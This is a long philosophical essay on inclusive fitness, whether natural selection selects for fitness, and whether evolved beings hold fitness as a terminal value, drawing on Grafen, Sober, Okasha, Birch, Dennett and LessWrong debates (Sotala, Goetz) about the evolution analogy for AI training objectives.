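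Under the link for populations with differing scores, there should be scope for selection at this equilibrium because people differ in fitness, yet neither A nor S is changing in frequency. Okasha and Paternotte explain that the link holds only because Grafen counts imaginary genes. A gene that happened to distinguish AS people would be expected to spread, even if no such gene exists.

Under these definitions, a population made up entirely of AS people has neither scope nor potential for selection, because everyone in it has the best phenotype. The expected frequencies of A and S among their children are still 50 percent, yet half of the children are AA or SS. Grafen describes a similar case, in which AA and BB individuals are both optimal but their AB offspring are not, and he accepts that an optimal population need not stay optimal. He argues in defence that selection builds well-designed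 organisms by changing gene frequencies, and that reshuffling genes into new genotypes contributes nothing to design.

Okasha and Paternotte's main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the four links would hold even if genetic obstacles were everywhere and hardly any organism was close to optimal. They would also hold if the feasible set were tiny. The links therefore cannot show that behavioural ecologists are right to expect organisms to be close to optimal. Grafen had suggested that obstacles such as sickle-cell anaemia are exceptional, but Okasha and Paternotte point out that interactions within and between genes are common. The success of research that assumes optimality may well show that such obstacles rarely matter, but they argue that the assumption would then be justified by that success rather than by the links.

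Grafen concedes much of this in his 2008 paper. He writes that the results do not directly show when a population will consist of optimal individuals, or even whether we should expect one to. He still thinks they suggest that populations at equilibrium will be at or near optimality much of the time. This is plausible, but it depends on which mutations arise and how they affect phenotypes, and his proofs leave both out.

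### Genetic stops and the long run

In 1996 the biologist Peter Hammerstein gave a different reason to expect good phenotypes, which he called the streetcar theory of evolution. Like a streetcar that makes many stops before the end of the line, a population may come to rest at a point that depends on its current genes, where many individuals have inferior phenotypes. A new mutation can then set it moving again. A stop is final only if no mutation can dislodge the population, and at a final stop individuals must be playing best responses to one another.

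In sickle-cell anaemia, for example, selection cannot make AS people breed true, but a mutation might put working copies of both A and S on the same chromosome, so that people could inherit the combination as a unit. The C allele is a more realistic example, if Hedrick is right that it can spread while rare.

Hammerstein's argument explains why the phenotypic gambit can succeed even though its picture of inheritance is wrong. But it describes a final stop without showing that a population will reach one or how long that would take. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, the population may never stop. Okasha and Paternotte add that evolution need not lead to an uninvadable state even when one exists and no genetic obstacle prevents it. The mutation needed to restart the streetcar may also never occur. Lehmann and Rousset's own theorem about uninvadable traits avoids the sickle-cell problem by assuming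 that an individual with two different alleles always has a trait between those of the two pure types.

### Whose inclusive fitness is it?

A further dispute concerns whether inclusive fitness belongs to individual organisms. Lehmann and Rousset prove that uninvadable traits maximise inclusive fitness in the best-response sense, however strong selection is. But in this general result, inclusive fitness belongs to an average carrier of an allele. It depends on how often carriers are among other carriers and on the roles they occupy, such as queen or worker. Those circumstances depend on who survived and reproduced in earlier generations.

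Suppose a gene makes animals stay near their birthplace. Over several generations, its carriers come to live among relatives that also carry it, which may change how much they gain by helping their neighbours. A single animal cannot cause this change by staying at home, because its ancestors have already determined who its neighbours are. An individual therefore cannot, in general, maximise the gene's inclusive fitness by varying its own behaviour.

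The difficulty nearly disappears if selection is weak. When a mutation changes behaviour only slightly, it barely affects whom its carriers interact with, so we can treat relatedness as fixed. Lehmann and Rousset prove that, to a first approximation, each individual at an uninvadable state then behaves as if it were maximising its own inclusive fitness, provided all the others do the same. They defend using an approximation by pointing out that engineers used Newton's mechanics to land people on the Moon.

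Weak selection also makes the assumption that effects add up closer to true. Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, uses the example of an alarm call that warns relatives but gives away the caller's position. An animal that has just called benefits less from other animals' calls, so the effects do not add. But if most animals call 50 percent of the time and mutants call 51 percent of the time, the ordinary losses and gains in fitness are proportional to the difference of 0.01, while the interaction between two mutants is proportional to its square, 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore.

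This approximation would be unrealistic if important adaptations usually arose in large steps. Fisher argued that they do not, and compared a mutation to a random turn of a microscope's focusing knob. A tiny turn has about a 50 percent chance of improving the focus, but a large one will probably overshoot. But the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that small improvements are easily lost by chance, and H. Allen Orr showed that the early steps towards an optimum tend to be larger than Fisher thought. The approximation should therefore be most reliable for the later refinements of a trait.

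Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, propose to keep inclusive fitness as a property of individuals by redefining it. Hamilton excluded any offspring that an organism owes to others' help. Fromhage and Jennions count all of its offspring, and then add its effects on relatives. Suppose a bird raises four chicks, one of which survives only because a relative helped. The bird gives up a fifth chick to help its sister raise four more, each of which counts for ½. Its inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 by Hamilton's definition and 4 + 2 = 6 by the new one. If it didn't help its sister, it would raise all five of its own chicks, and the figures would be 4 and 5. Helping adds 1 under either definition, so the bird should help whichever one is used.

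Different versions of inclusive fitness can disagree when fitness effects are not additive. Fromhage and Jennions argue that their version then predicts the long-run outcome better, because most of the genome benefits from suppressing any gene that harms the organism's overall ability to pass on genes. This is an argument about what tends to happen, not a proof. They also warn that a phenotype can have higher inclusive fitness than its feasible alternatives even if inclusive fitness does not rise over evolutionary time.

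We still could not determine an animal's inclusive fitness by studying that animal in isolation. Birch describes inclusive fitness as a property of an individual that consists partly of the individual's causal relations to its relatives. Grafen accepts that biologists who measure relatedness differently could assign different inclusive fitnesses to the same organism.

### A field test on great tits

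Great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, typically lay eight or nine eggs. Pairs with larger clutches, of up to about twelve, tend to have more young that survive to breed, so most pairs seem to lay too few. But pairs may differ in how many chicks they can feed, and each may lay the number that suits it.

Pettifor, Perrins and McCleery tested this in a 1988 study. They moved newly hatched chicks between nests so that some pairs had more chicks than they had laid eggs, and others had fewer. Pairs generally had the most surviving young when they raised about as many chicks as they had laid eggs. Extra chicks would therefore not have helped a pair that laid eight eggs, even if another pair did best with eleven.

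The experiment is strong evidence because it compares what each pair did with what the same pair might have done, the comparison Grafen's programme uses. But adding chicks after hatching spares the mother the effort of laying and incubating more eggs, and the survivors from one brood are only part of a bird's lifetime inclusive fitness.

The evidence on social behaviour is harder to interpret. Lehmann and Rousset discuss a 2014 review by Andrew Bourke, who collected field estimates of *rb* − *c* and found only a weak tendency for them to be positive. This result is consistent with Hamilton's rule, because if a population is already close to a maximum, a little more helping should bring almost no further gain, and the estimates should be near zero. They could also be near zero because the measurements were too imprecise to detect a real effect.

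Birch defends inclusive fitness as a standard for judging whether a small change to a social trait is an improvement, but he thinks there can be "no mathematical proof that the optimization of inclusive fitness is widespread". How close organisms come to the standard depends on the supply of mutations, the reliability of inheritance, the strength of random drift and how long the environment stays stable. Finding a trait close to its local optimum is some evidence that conditions favoured its gradual improvement. Biologists can therefore assume maximisation to generate hypotheses, but they have to test each one in the field. For example, they might predict that a pair of great tits will do worse with a larger or smaller brood than its own.

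## Whether fitness is what selection selects for or a measure of selection

In 2023 Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argued on LessWrong that natural selection favours particular traits, such as dark wings or thick fur, rather than fitness itself, and that the favoured traits change with circumstances. Fitness is a number that biologists calculate to describe how strongly selection favours each trait. However, behavioural ecologists often predict an animal's traits correctly by working out which ones would give it the highest fitness, and their success might suggest that selection does select for fitness itself.

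Alignment writers often argue that an AI may not pursue the goal its engineers optimise it for, because evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness and yet humans use contraception. In reply, Sotala denied that evolution optimised humans for fitness. If selection never had a single target, humans cannot have departed from it. He thinks they mostly still want what selection made their ancestors want.

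One of his examples is the peppered moth. Most peppered moths in England were once light, which hid them from birds. When soot blackened the cities, dark moths became more common, and when the air cleared, light ones became common again. A biologist could say that selection was raising mean fitness in both periods, but it favoured dark wings in one and light wings in the other.

### The moth breeder

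Sotala then imagined breeding moths for a light colour. One gene has a light allele, B1, and a dark allele, B2. The breeder judges by eye, so picks some moths with darker genotypes too. Each chosen moth contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm) to the next generation.

| Genotype | Moths | Share chosen | Moths that breed | Copies of B1 passed on | Copies of B2 passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 36 | 100% | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
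| B1B2 | 48 | 75% | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2B2 | 16 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | – | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The original moths held 120 copies of B1, so its fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120, or 45. They held 80 copies of B2, so its fitness is 2,600 ÷ 80, or 32.5. B1 rises from 60 to 67.5 percent of all copies. If the breeder keeps to the same percentages, mean fitness rises from 40 to about 41.9 in the next generation.

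Sotala found it strange to describe this as optimising the moths for fitness. The breeder wants light moths, and the figures of 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly the breeder's choices favour each allele. If the breeder wanted dark moths instead and applied the same percentages in reverse, the fitnesses would be 30 for B1 and 42.5 for B2, and mean fitness would again rise as the favoured allele spread. Whatever the breeder chooses has the highest fitness by definition. Sotala added that the equations stay the same if birds do the choosing.

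The philosopher Steven Kimbrough took a similar view in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology* (1980). He examined four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argued that on each of them fitness measures the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness". Sewall Wright, for example, defined selection as any directed change in gene frequency that does not come from mutation or immigration.

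But a quantity can be both a measure and a target. A dairy farmer may use milk yield to compare cows and also breed for it. To show that fitness is only a measure, Sotala must also claim that selection in a wild population has some other target, as it does in the breeder's population.

### Colour first or survival first

A commenter objected to extending the argument from the breeder to the birds. The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines each allele's fitness, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which moths survive and therefore which colour becomes common.

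Suppose we change Sotala's figures so that B1B1 moths are half as fertile and contribute 50 gametes each. With the same choices as before, B1 passes on 3,600 copies and its fitness falls to 30, while B2 stays at 32.5, so B2, the dark allele, now spreads. A breeder who wanted light moths would see the stock darkening and stop using the darker ones, but birds would not compensate, and the dark allele would keep spreading.

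Changing the moths' fertility tests for a target, much as changing the formula showed what gradient ascent was aimed at. The test identifies lightness as the breeder's target but no colour as a target in the wild, where the moths that reproduce better become more common whatever they look like. Sotala is right that the same equations describe one generation of either process, but they omit what the breeder would do next.

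### One strategy for every environment

Another commenter suggested that selection may have favoured a single thing all along. Selection favours long fur in a cold place and short fur in a warm one, but it favours the rule "long fur if cold, short fur if warm" in both. Some animals do adjust their coats this way. One could extend the rule to specify, for every circumstance, whatever would leave the most gene copies. Selection would always favour this enormous rule, because it is inclusive fitness "unrolled" into a strategy.

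The same commenter explained why no animal follows the whole rule. In a population that stays in the cold for thousands of generations, the conditional rule and plain long fur produce the same coat. Mutations that break the unused half of the rule do no harm, so they accumulate. Some of the yeast populations that Buskirk and colleagues studied similarly lost their immunity to a toxin that the surrounding yeast no longer made. Complicated rules also use resources. A dragonfly would need a much larger brain to work out how to maximise its inclusive fitness, and the energy and space for that brain would make the dragonfly less fit.

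So the unrolled strategy gives selection a constant target in principle. In practice, selection can favour one strategy over another only if they behave differently in the conditions a population actually meets, and it produces whatever works in those conditions without drawbacks that outweigh the benefits. The full strategy also has no definite content until someone lists the environments and works out what does best in each.

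### AlphaGo and the toxin-making bacteria

The commenter who objected to the moth example also compared evolution to the training of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo improved partly by playing against versions of itself. Winning remained the objective throughout training, while the useful tactics changed. A tactic might earn a reward early on by beating weak opponents, then stop earning one after the opponents learned to defend against it.

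Sotala answered that the reversals in evolution can be more drastic. In the rock-paper-scissors contest among toxin-making bacteria, selection favours making the toxin while neighbouring bacteria are sensitive to it and disfavours it once they are immune. He compared this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning until it wins consistently, then rewarding it for losing, then switching back.

That comparison seems mistaken, because making the toxin corresponds to a tactic in Go, which training can also reward at one stage and punish at another. Rewarding AlphaGo for losing would correspond to a world in which bacteria that left fewer descendants became more common. Sotala anticipated this reply, arguing that AlphaGo's rewards consistently shape it towards winning positions, whereas evolution gave humans many motives, some only distantly related to having children. But this argument concerns what the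 trained or evolved system pursues, and leaves open what training or selection favours.

It also does not matter that fitness measured relative to the population mean always averages 1, because that average would stay the same even if the organisms became better adapted. Similarly, when a Go program plays itself, every win is also a loss, so its average win rate stays at one half however much its play improves.

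A better reason for distinguishing the two cases is that the rules of Go determine who has won before training adjusts anything. Anyone can score a finished game without knowing which version of the program the engineers kept. The births and deaths of bacteria don't follow a separate score, so evolution still fails the fifth condition on the checklist, that the objective is specified separately from the thing being adjusted.

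### The circularity worry

Sotala's remark that whatever is selected has the highest fitness by definition resembles an old complaint about Darwinism. If "the fittest" means "those that leave the most offspring", then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true of any population and explains nothing.

The standard repair is to define fitness by expected rather than actual offspring. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2001) gives the example of an organism with a 50 percent chance of no offspring, a 25 percent chance of one, and a 12.5 percent chance each of two and three. Its expected number of offspring is 0.875, which is roughly the average it would have if it lived its life many times in identical circumstances. In its one actual life it may have none or three. A fitter type can therefore lose out through bad luck, and a biologist who says that a type spread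 because it was fitter could be wrong.

The repair leaves some definitional links in place, because suitable assumptions about inheritance and population size still imply that the fitter type will probably spread. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, accepts that careful models of selection are true *a priori*, meaning they can be known without observation. Kimbrough similarly held that it is true by definition that selection produces evolution unless something counterbalances it. But it is a historical claim, which could have been false, that selection has often occurred and that it produced most species.

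So the theory of evolution has empirical content, but the general statement that selection favours fitter types is too close to a definition to be evidence that fitness is selection's target.

### Selection of and selection for

Sober distinguishes the kinds of object that a process selects from the properties that cause it to select them. His example is a toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. The toy also has discs inside it, with holes that get smaller towards the bottom, so when a child shakes it, the green balls end up lowest. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size, because a ball's colour has no effect on whether it fits through a hole.

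Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts replace animals without them, both traits spread, but only pumping helps an animal survive. By Sober's definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. A biologist could in principle test which trait is selected for by muffling the sound of some hearts and stopping others from pumping.

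The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection, being mindless, cannot distinguish between traits that always occur together. Sober replied that one trait can be a cause and the other not, even if no mind distinguishes them. Experiments can show that the heart's pumping matters and its thumping does not, but this was true before anyone tested it. "Selection for" a trait therefore does not imply that anything has a goal.

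The two critics also objected that whether the toy selects small balls or large ones depends on which its user wants. Sober agreed about the toy, where he had stipulated that the object of the game was to reach the bottom. But he wrote that the "name of the game" in natural selection is unambiguous, because there is selection for traits that enhance survival and reproduction.

On Sober's definition, Sotala is right that selection is for traits rather than for fitness. In Sober's toy, reaching the bottom is what it means for the toy to select a ball, and size is the property that gets the ball there. Similarly, reproductive success is part of what it means for nature to select an organism, and traits such as dark wings or a strong heart help bring it about.

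Some philosophers instead treat fitness as the ability to survive and reproduce, as distinct from actual success, and define selection as differences in success that this ability causes. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler argues against this view with a case Sober described in 1984. Type A is more vulnerable to disease and type B to predators. Suppose 60 percent of A survive disease and 90 percent of those survive predators, while for B the figures are reversed. Then 54 percent of each type survive. Their fitnesses are equal, yet there is selection for resisting disease and for avoiding predators. If the disease disappeared, 90 percent of A and 60 percent of B would survive, and A would spread.

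Jeler also cites Ulrika Candolin's (2004) laboratory study of how males of the water boatman *Sigara falleni*, an aquatic insect, compete for mates. Large bodies helped males compete, but large claw-like segments on their front legs hindered them. Large males tended to have large segments, so the two effects offset each other and there was no net selection on segment size.

These cases also show that Sotala's account needs correcting. An allele's fitness measures the net result of everything associated with carrying it, which may differ from how strongly selection favours any one trait. Two strong selection pressures can cancel each other out, so equal fitnesses do not show that selection is absent.

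### Over how many generations?

Anyone who says that selection selects for fitness also has to say how many generations of descendants to count. In Sober's example from Ronald Fisher's work on sex ratios, one mother has five sons and five daughters, and another has ten daughters. If we count only children, the two are equally fit. But suppose that females outnumber males three to one in the children's generation, and that each female has 4 young. Every child has one father, so males average 12. The mother of ten daughters can then expect 40 grandchildren, while the mother with both sexes can expect 5 × 4 + 5 × 12, or 80.

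The geneticist John Thoday proposed defining fitness as the probability of having descendants after 100 million years. Sober sees no need to choose between short and long periods. One baby may be more likely than another to reach the age of 20 but less likely to reach 60, and both facts can be useful. Likewise, one trait can be fitter than another over one generation but less fit over fifty. But then the fitness that is supposed to be the target of selection depends on the period.

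Even over a fixed period, the expected number of offspring can be a poor guide to success. Suppose a population of 10 has an even chance each year of tripling or dying out. After three years its expected size is 33.75, but there is a seven in eight chance that it has died out. Abrams (2009) notes that a type with fewer expected offspring than another can have a better chance of long-term success. For example, members of one clonal type always have 2 offspring, while all members of another have 1 in bad years and 3.5 in good years. If good and bad years are equally likely, the variable type has the higher expected number, 2.25. But after ten good years and ten bad ones, with one generation a year, a founder of the steady type has 1,048,576 descendants and a founder of the variable type has about 276,000.

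Variation in offspring number within a generation also affects which type selection favours. Sober describes a bird with ten eggs whose nests each have a one in ten chance of escaping predators. On average one chick survives whether the bird lays the eggs in one nest or splits them between two, but the chance of losing them all is 90 percent with one nest and 81 percent with two. The geneticist John Gillespie showed that selection favours the less variable strategy, and that the advantage shrinks as the population grows. His formula for a type's fitness therefore includes the size of the whole population.

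Theorists respond to such cases by changing the definition of fitness until it predicts which type will spread. Where conditions vary between generations, for instance, they use the geometric mean, which multiplies the fitness values for *n* generations together and takes the *n*th root. An engineer whose solver misses the highest point of a function concludes that the solver failed, and doesn't change the function. The theorists' response is strong evidence for Sotala's view, because people revise a measure in this way but not an objective that they set beforehand.

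### Whose fitness?

Absolute and relative fitness can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a population consists entirely of clonal type A, with a fitness of 1.2. Mean fitness relative to the fittest type present is then 1. If one individual of type B appears, with a fitness of 1.5, B becomes the reference and mean relative fitness drops to about 0.8, although nobody has fewer offspring. It rises back to 1 as B takes over. Conversely, bacteria that make toxins grow more slowly but gain fitness relative to the rivals they kill.

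The answer also depends on whether we measure the fitness of alleles, organisms or species. Under meiotic drive, for instance, the fittest allele can have the least fit carriers. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of the first shark embryo to eat its siblings in the womb. Doing so improved the embryo's own prospects but may have harmed its species.

In 2024 a LessWrong user called tailcalled asked which organisms are winning if we consider all life together. *Pelagibacter communis*, a tiny marine bacterium with about 10²⁸ members, supposedly wins by number of individuals. Plants, and probably trees in particular, win by weight. Algae and grasses win by the energy that flows through them. Humans win by none of these measures, although a commenter suggested that they would win by the amount of energy they control.

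Sotala replied that asking for the inclusive fitness of a species is something of a category mistake, since biologists usually assign fitness to types within a species. That answers the puzzle well, but it also limits what people can mean when they call fitness the target of selection. Differences in fitness explain why one kind of moth replaces another, but they don't provide a common scale for comparing moths, trees and bacteria.

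### The version that survives

A limited claim withstands these objections. Within one population, selection tends to spread whichever heritable type reproduces best under current conditions, and if conditions change so that another type reproduces best, it tends to spread that one instead. The claim must specify a period and a suitable measure of reproduction, and it allows that chance and sexual inheritance can interfere with this process.

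Soot may arrive for reasons unrelated to moths, but once it has, which colour does better is not random. Sotala grants less than this when he describes the favoured traits as being, in an important sense, chosen at random. We can explain why a city's moths are dark by saying that birds ate the light ones, without mentioning fitness. But to predict what will happen when the soot clears, we need the more general fact that selection favours whatever helps moths reproduce in their environment.

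## Whether evolved beings have fitness as their terminal value

Even if selection reliably spreads whatever reproduces best, the organisms it produces may want something other than reproductive success. Goetz denied this for humans, at least at the deepest level, because he thought all their terminal values were facts about allele frequencies. Several critics on LessWrong treated him as simply wrong about what people desire, but he had an argument for his view.

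### Goetz's argument

In the comments under *Uncategories and empty categories*, Goetz argued that genetic values are terminal "because they don't serve other values and hence don't change". He reasoned that reproductive success is the feedback that shaped human minds, because designs that reproduced badly disappeared. The things people consciously want vary between societies and often conflict, as we would expect of rules of thumb that serve something else. We would work out what a thermostat regulates in a similar way. Its switch goes on and off all day while the room stays at roughly the same temperature, so we would look for whatever makes the switch change.

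He also replied to the objection that hardly anyone thinks about allele frequencies. A computer that controls a robot arm only computes numbers, yet those numbers make the arm move. Human brains, he argued, could similarly raise inclusive fitness without containing any concept of it.

The argument's weak point is that it treats an individual and an evolving population as the same system. The thermostat that senses a cold room is the one that responds, but having no children does not in itself change a person's brain. It only makes the person's alleles slightly rarer in the next generation. Feedback from reproduction therefore adjusts a population over many generations, with each person as a single trial. Within one lifetime, the feedback comes from hunger, pain, pleasure and other people's approval. By Goetz's own criterion, an individual's terminal values would be closer to these than to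 allele frequencies.

If a technician disconnects a robot arm's motors, a computer that gets no reports of the arm's position will go on producing the same numbers, so it was never steering by the arm's position. Similarly, contraception disconnects sex from reproduction, but the desire for sex continues. Goetz granted that some human heuristics no longer optimise fitness, but he thought this was not worth dwelling on. Yet these cases are the most informative, because they are the only ones where pursuing the two candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

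One of his own examples also counts against the idea that genetic values stay fixed. He described parents who learn that their son is gay and come to value his happiness above social pressure. In his terms, they have "overwritten their terminal genetic values with instrumental human values". If the learned value permanently overrides the genetic one, the genetic value has not stayed fixed in those parents.

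### Where a value comes from and what it is about

One commenter told Goetz that the cause of a value doesn't change what the value is. The commenter wanted happy grandchildren because they would bring happiness, and would stop wanting them if they seemed likely to be miserable. Goetz replied that the reason for all such values, traced back far enough, is genetic fitness.

Selection can explain why people love their children without making that love a desire for copies of their genes. Similarly, a child may believe that seven eights are fifty-six because a teacher drilled it into the class, but the belief is about numbers, not the teacher.

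The critic who called terminal values a property of minds proposed a way to recognise them. People care how an instrumental goal works because they want it to lead to something else, whereas they don't care what produces a terminal goal. For example, learning about the hormones behind love doesn't usually stop people from loving. The test is imperfect, since people sometimes disown a want after discovering that an advertiser planted it, but its evidence at least comes from the person whose values are in question.

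If tracing causes backwards reveals terminal values, it is also unclear why the tracing should stop at genes. A commenter parodied Goetz by saying that the reason for all our values is ultimately atoms. Goetz answered that atoms do not push a species' values in any particular direction, and that selection bounds the system "at the bottom". This is a fair reply about atoms, which are present whatever a person values. Entropy is harder to dismiss because it does have a direction, so Goetz had to rely on feedback to exclude it. That again raises the question of which system the feedback corrects, and he gave no reason for stopping at selection instead of at the rewards in a person's brain.

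A process that maximises something does not have to produce beings that try to maximise it. Breeding cows for milk, for example, does not make them want to give it. Goetz accepted this, so he still needed evidence about people themselves.

Goetz's defender proposed that "terminal" is relative to a system, so that fitness is internal to evolution and external to humans. This resolves much of the disagreement, because Goetz can be right about evolution while his critics are right about humans. But accepting it means giving up his conclusion, because he wanted to know which values a Friendly AI should preserve on behalf of humans, and a value external to humans doesn't answer that. The proposal also doesn't answer the critic's point that evolution has no mind.

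### The process, the gene and the organism

Biologists regularly talk about goals without meaning that anything has a mind. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this agential thinking and examines it in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha distinguishes two types. Type 1 treats a product of selection, such as an organism, as an agent with a goal, while type 2 treats selection itself as the agent. Okasha thinks type 1 is often justified but type 2 tends to cause confusion, partly because selection does not reliably maximise anything except under restrictive assumptions.

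Even type 1 usually describes what a trait is for. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers lay, and a biologist might say that they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, defends this kind of statement as a summary of why the behaviour evolved. The bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for the statement to describe what goes on inside the bee. Concluding that bees really value the queen's offspring would confuse why the behaviour evolved with what triggers it.

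Agential thinking also requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose, which means that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, normally the organism's own fitness. He gives three cases in which this condition is only partly met.

- In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some X chromosomes carry genes that stop a male from making sperm with a Y chromosome. The male makes far fewer viable sperm, but the X chromosome spreads.
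- An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. A sheep is then more likely to eat the ant, which the fluke needs in order to complete its life cycle.
- In an imagined case, a gene makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. We could explain how the gene spreads, but not by saying what the mouse is trying to achieve, because she is destroying her own offspring.

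Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. A strict reading of Okasha's condition would exclude almost every organism, since most genomes contain some internal conflict. Humans also count as agents even though they want incompatible things. In a later paper, Okasha requires only a high degree of unity, which answers the objection about organisms but makes it harder to say when a biologist should stop treating the organism as the agent and turn to its genes.

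Unity of purpose isn't sufficient for agency either. Birch's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* points out that the parts of a watch all serve one purpose, yet nobody thinks of the watch as an agent. Birch suspects that we think of organisms as agents because they also behave flexibly, and so face something like a choice. A gene doesn't face anything like a choice. One allele just replaces another in the population, though biologists may imagine a place in the genome "choosing" which allele to adopt. Birch therefore regards agency as more of a fiction for genes than for organisms.

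This is awkward for Goetz, because he described human terminal values as statements about allele frequencies. Spreading a particular allele is at most an as-if goal of that allele. An organism can have a different as-if goal, such as its own reproduction or inclusive fitness, and we can't infer what the organism actually values from either kind of goal.

### Selection and rational choice

If organisms behave as though they wanted fitness, we might predict evolution by asking what a rational agent with that desire would choose. Sober called this the heuristic of personification in a 1998 essay, *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution*, and argued that it can mislead.

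One of his examples is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a rational player who cannot influence the other player defects. But suppose, with the same payoffs as before, half the population cooperates and 90 percent of meetings are between two individuals of the same type, perhaps because relatives live close together. Cooperators then average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 offspring, while defectors average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Selection favours cooperation, although the rational player would defect.

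Sober acknowledged that this conclusion depends on a disputed principle, that a rational agent should take an option that does better whatever the other player does. Some decision theorists would let an agent treat its own choice as evidence about the other player's, and such an agent would compare 2.7 with 1.4 and cooperate.

Birch describes a more damaging case, devised by the economist Arthur Robson. Members of type A have either 1 or 9 offspring, and those of type B have either 1 or 8, with equal odds in both cases. An organism that wanted as many offspring as possible would rather be an A. But one chance event, such as a good or bad summer, decides the outcome for every A in a generation, whereas each B's outcome is independent of the others. The B type therefore grows by a factor of about 4.5 in every generation. Over one good and one bad generation, the A type multiplies by 9 × 1,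 or 9, and the B type by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20.

So selection would favour organisms that choose B's gamble, rather than organisms whose terminal value is their own expected number of offspring. Birch sees this as a subtle conflict of interest between an organism and its genes. Less single-minded rivals could replace even a creature that cared only about reproducing, if what it valued was its expected number of offspring.

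### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it a mistake to look for a sharp line between real and as-if goals. We take the intentional stance towards something, whether a person, a dog or a chess program, when we predict its behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. On his view, the useful question is whether the stance helps us understand the behaviour, and there is no further fact about whether the beliefs and desires are genuine.

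Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, takes the same stance towards natural selection, which he calls Mother Nature, but insists that it has no foresight and represents nothing. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that attributing beliefs to Mother Nature adds nothing, because she simply does what she "desires". A person's beliefs matter when predicting what they will do because those beliefs can be false. Someone who wrongly thinks there is milk in the fridge will walk to the fridge, but selection has no comparable errors to explain.

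Dennett accepts Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes, but he draws a different conclusion from Goetz about what people pursue. He imagines someone who wants to hibernate until 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the hibernation capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots for four centuries, so its builder must let it form plans and goals of its own. Some of these may turn out badly for the sleeper. A different robot might even persuade the robot to give up its mission.

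Dennett argues that human beings are in a similar position. He says we originally existed to preserve our genes, but what we see as our interests may differ from what preserves them, and we can learn to ignore that purpose and choose our own highest good. So Dennett can hold that human minds get their meaning from natural selection and still deny that humans must value what selection favoured.

### Four tests for having a goal

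Much of this dispute depends on what counts as evidence of a goal. Philosophers and scientists have used at least four tests, which can give different results for the same behaviour.

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan later developed a related account of "proper functions", in which a thing's history of selection determines what it is for. Dennett illustrates her idea with a vending machine device that accepts American quarters. It also accepts certain Panamanian coins, which have the same size, weight and metal. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the device because it accepts those coins, the device's function changes even though its mechanism stays the same.

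That is acceptable for a coin detector but strange for a person's values, because two people with identical brains would value different things if their ancestors had survived for different reasons. Wright himself distinguished functions from goals. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, and experiments with lamps can show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright called this the behaviour's goal and said that its function was to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the function is more likely something like avoiding predators, but he agrees that a behaviour's goal and function can differ.

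On the test of **predictive usefulness**, a thing has a goal if attributing one helps us predict what it does. Gardner (2019) defends agential thinking in biology partly on these grounds, arguing that people solve many problems far more easily when they think in terms of agents with goals. But a useful description can be wrong about the mechanism. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seem to scan the ground and plan a route first. Okasha reports a simpler explanation, based on experiments, in which the spider decides which way to move at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines.

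A stricter test requires the system to have an internal representation of the goal that guides its behaviour. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson devised a way to look for this in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. A rat that keeps pressing is acting only from habit, while one that stops was guided by the value it places on the food. Dickinson also requires the rat to be sensitive to whether pressing produces the food, a requirement Okasha considers too demanding.

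The philosopher Ernest Nagel treated persistence as a mark of goal-directed systems, meaning that they reach the same end from different starting points and make up for disturbances. The human body, for example, keeps the water content of blood at about 90 percent. But a marble released anywhere in a bowl also reaches the bottom, so Nagel had to add another condition to exclude it. The same behaviour may also fit several goals equally well.

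We can compare the tests by applying them to a thermostat, a moth at a lamp and a person who uses contraception. One recent explanation of the moth's behaviour is that flying insects keep their backs towards the brightest part of their surroundings. At night this is normally the sky, so the reflex keeps them upright, but near a lamp it makes them circle.

| Test | Thermostat | Moth at a lamp | Person using contraception |
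|---|---|---|---|
| Selected function | Keeping the room near a set temperature | Probably staying upright in flight | Reproduction, as the function of sexual desire |
| Predictive usefulness | "It wants the room at 20°C" works, but so does a description of the switch | "It wants the lamp" predicts that it stays nearby, but not that it circles | Wanting pleasure or closeness predicts more than wanting offspring |
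| Internal representation | A setting, which it compares with the measured temperature | The direction of the light, with no sign that it represents an end | A partner, and often a plan to avoid pregnancy |
| Persistence | Heats for longer if a window is open, but tries nothing else if the heater fails | Keeps circling even when this harms it | Desire continues when conception is very unlikely |

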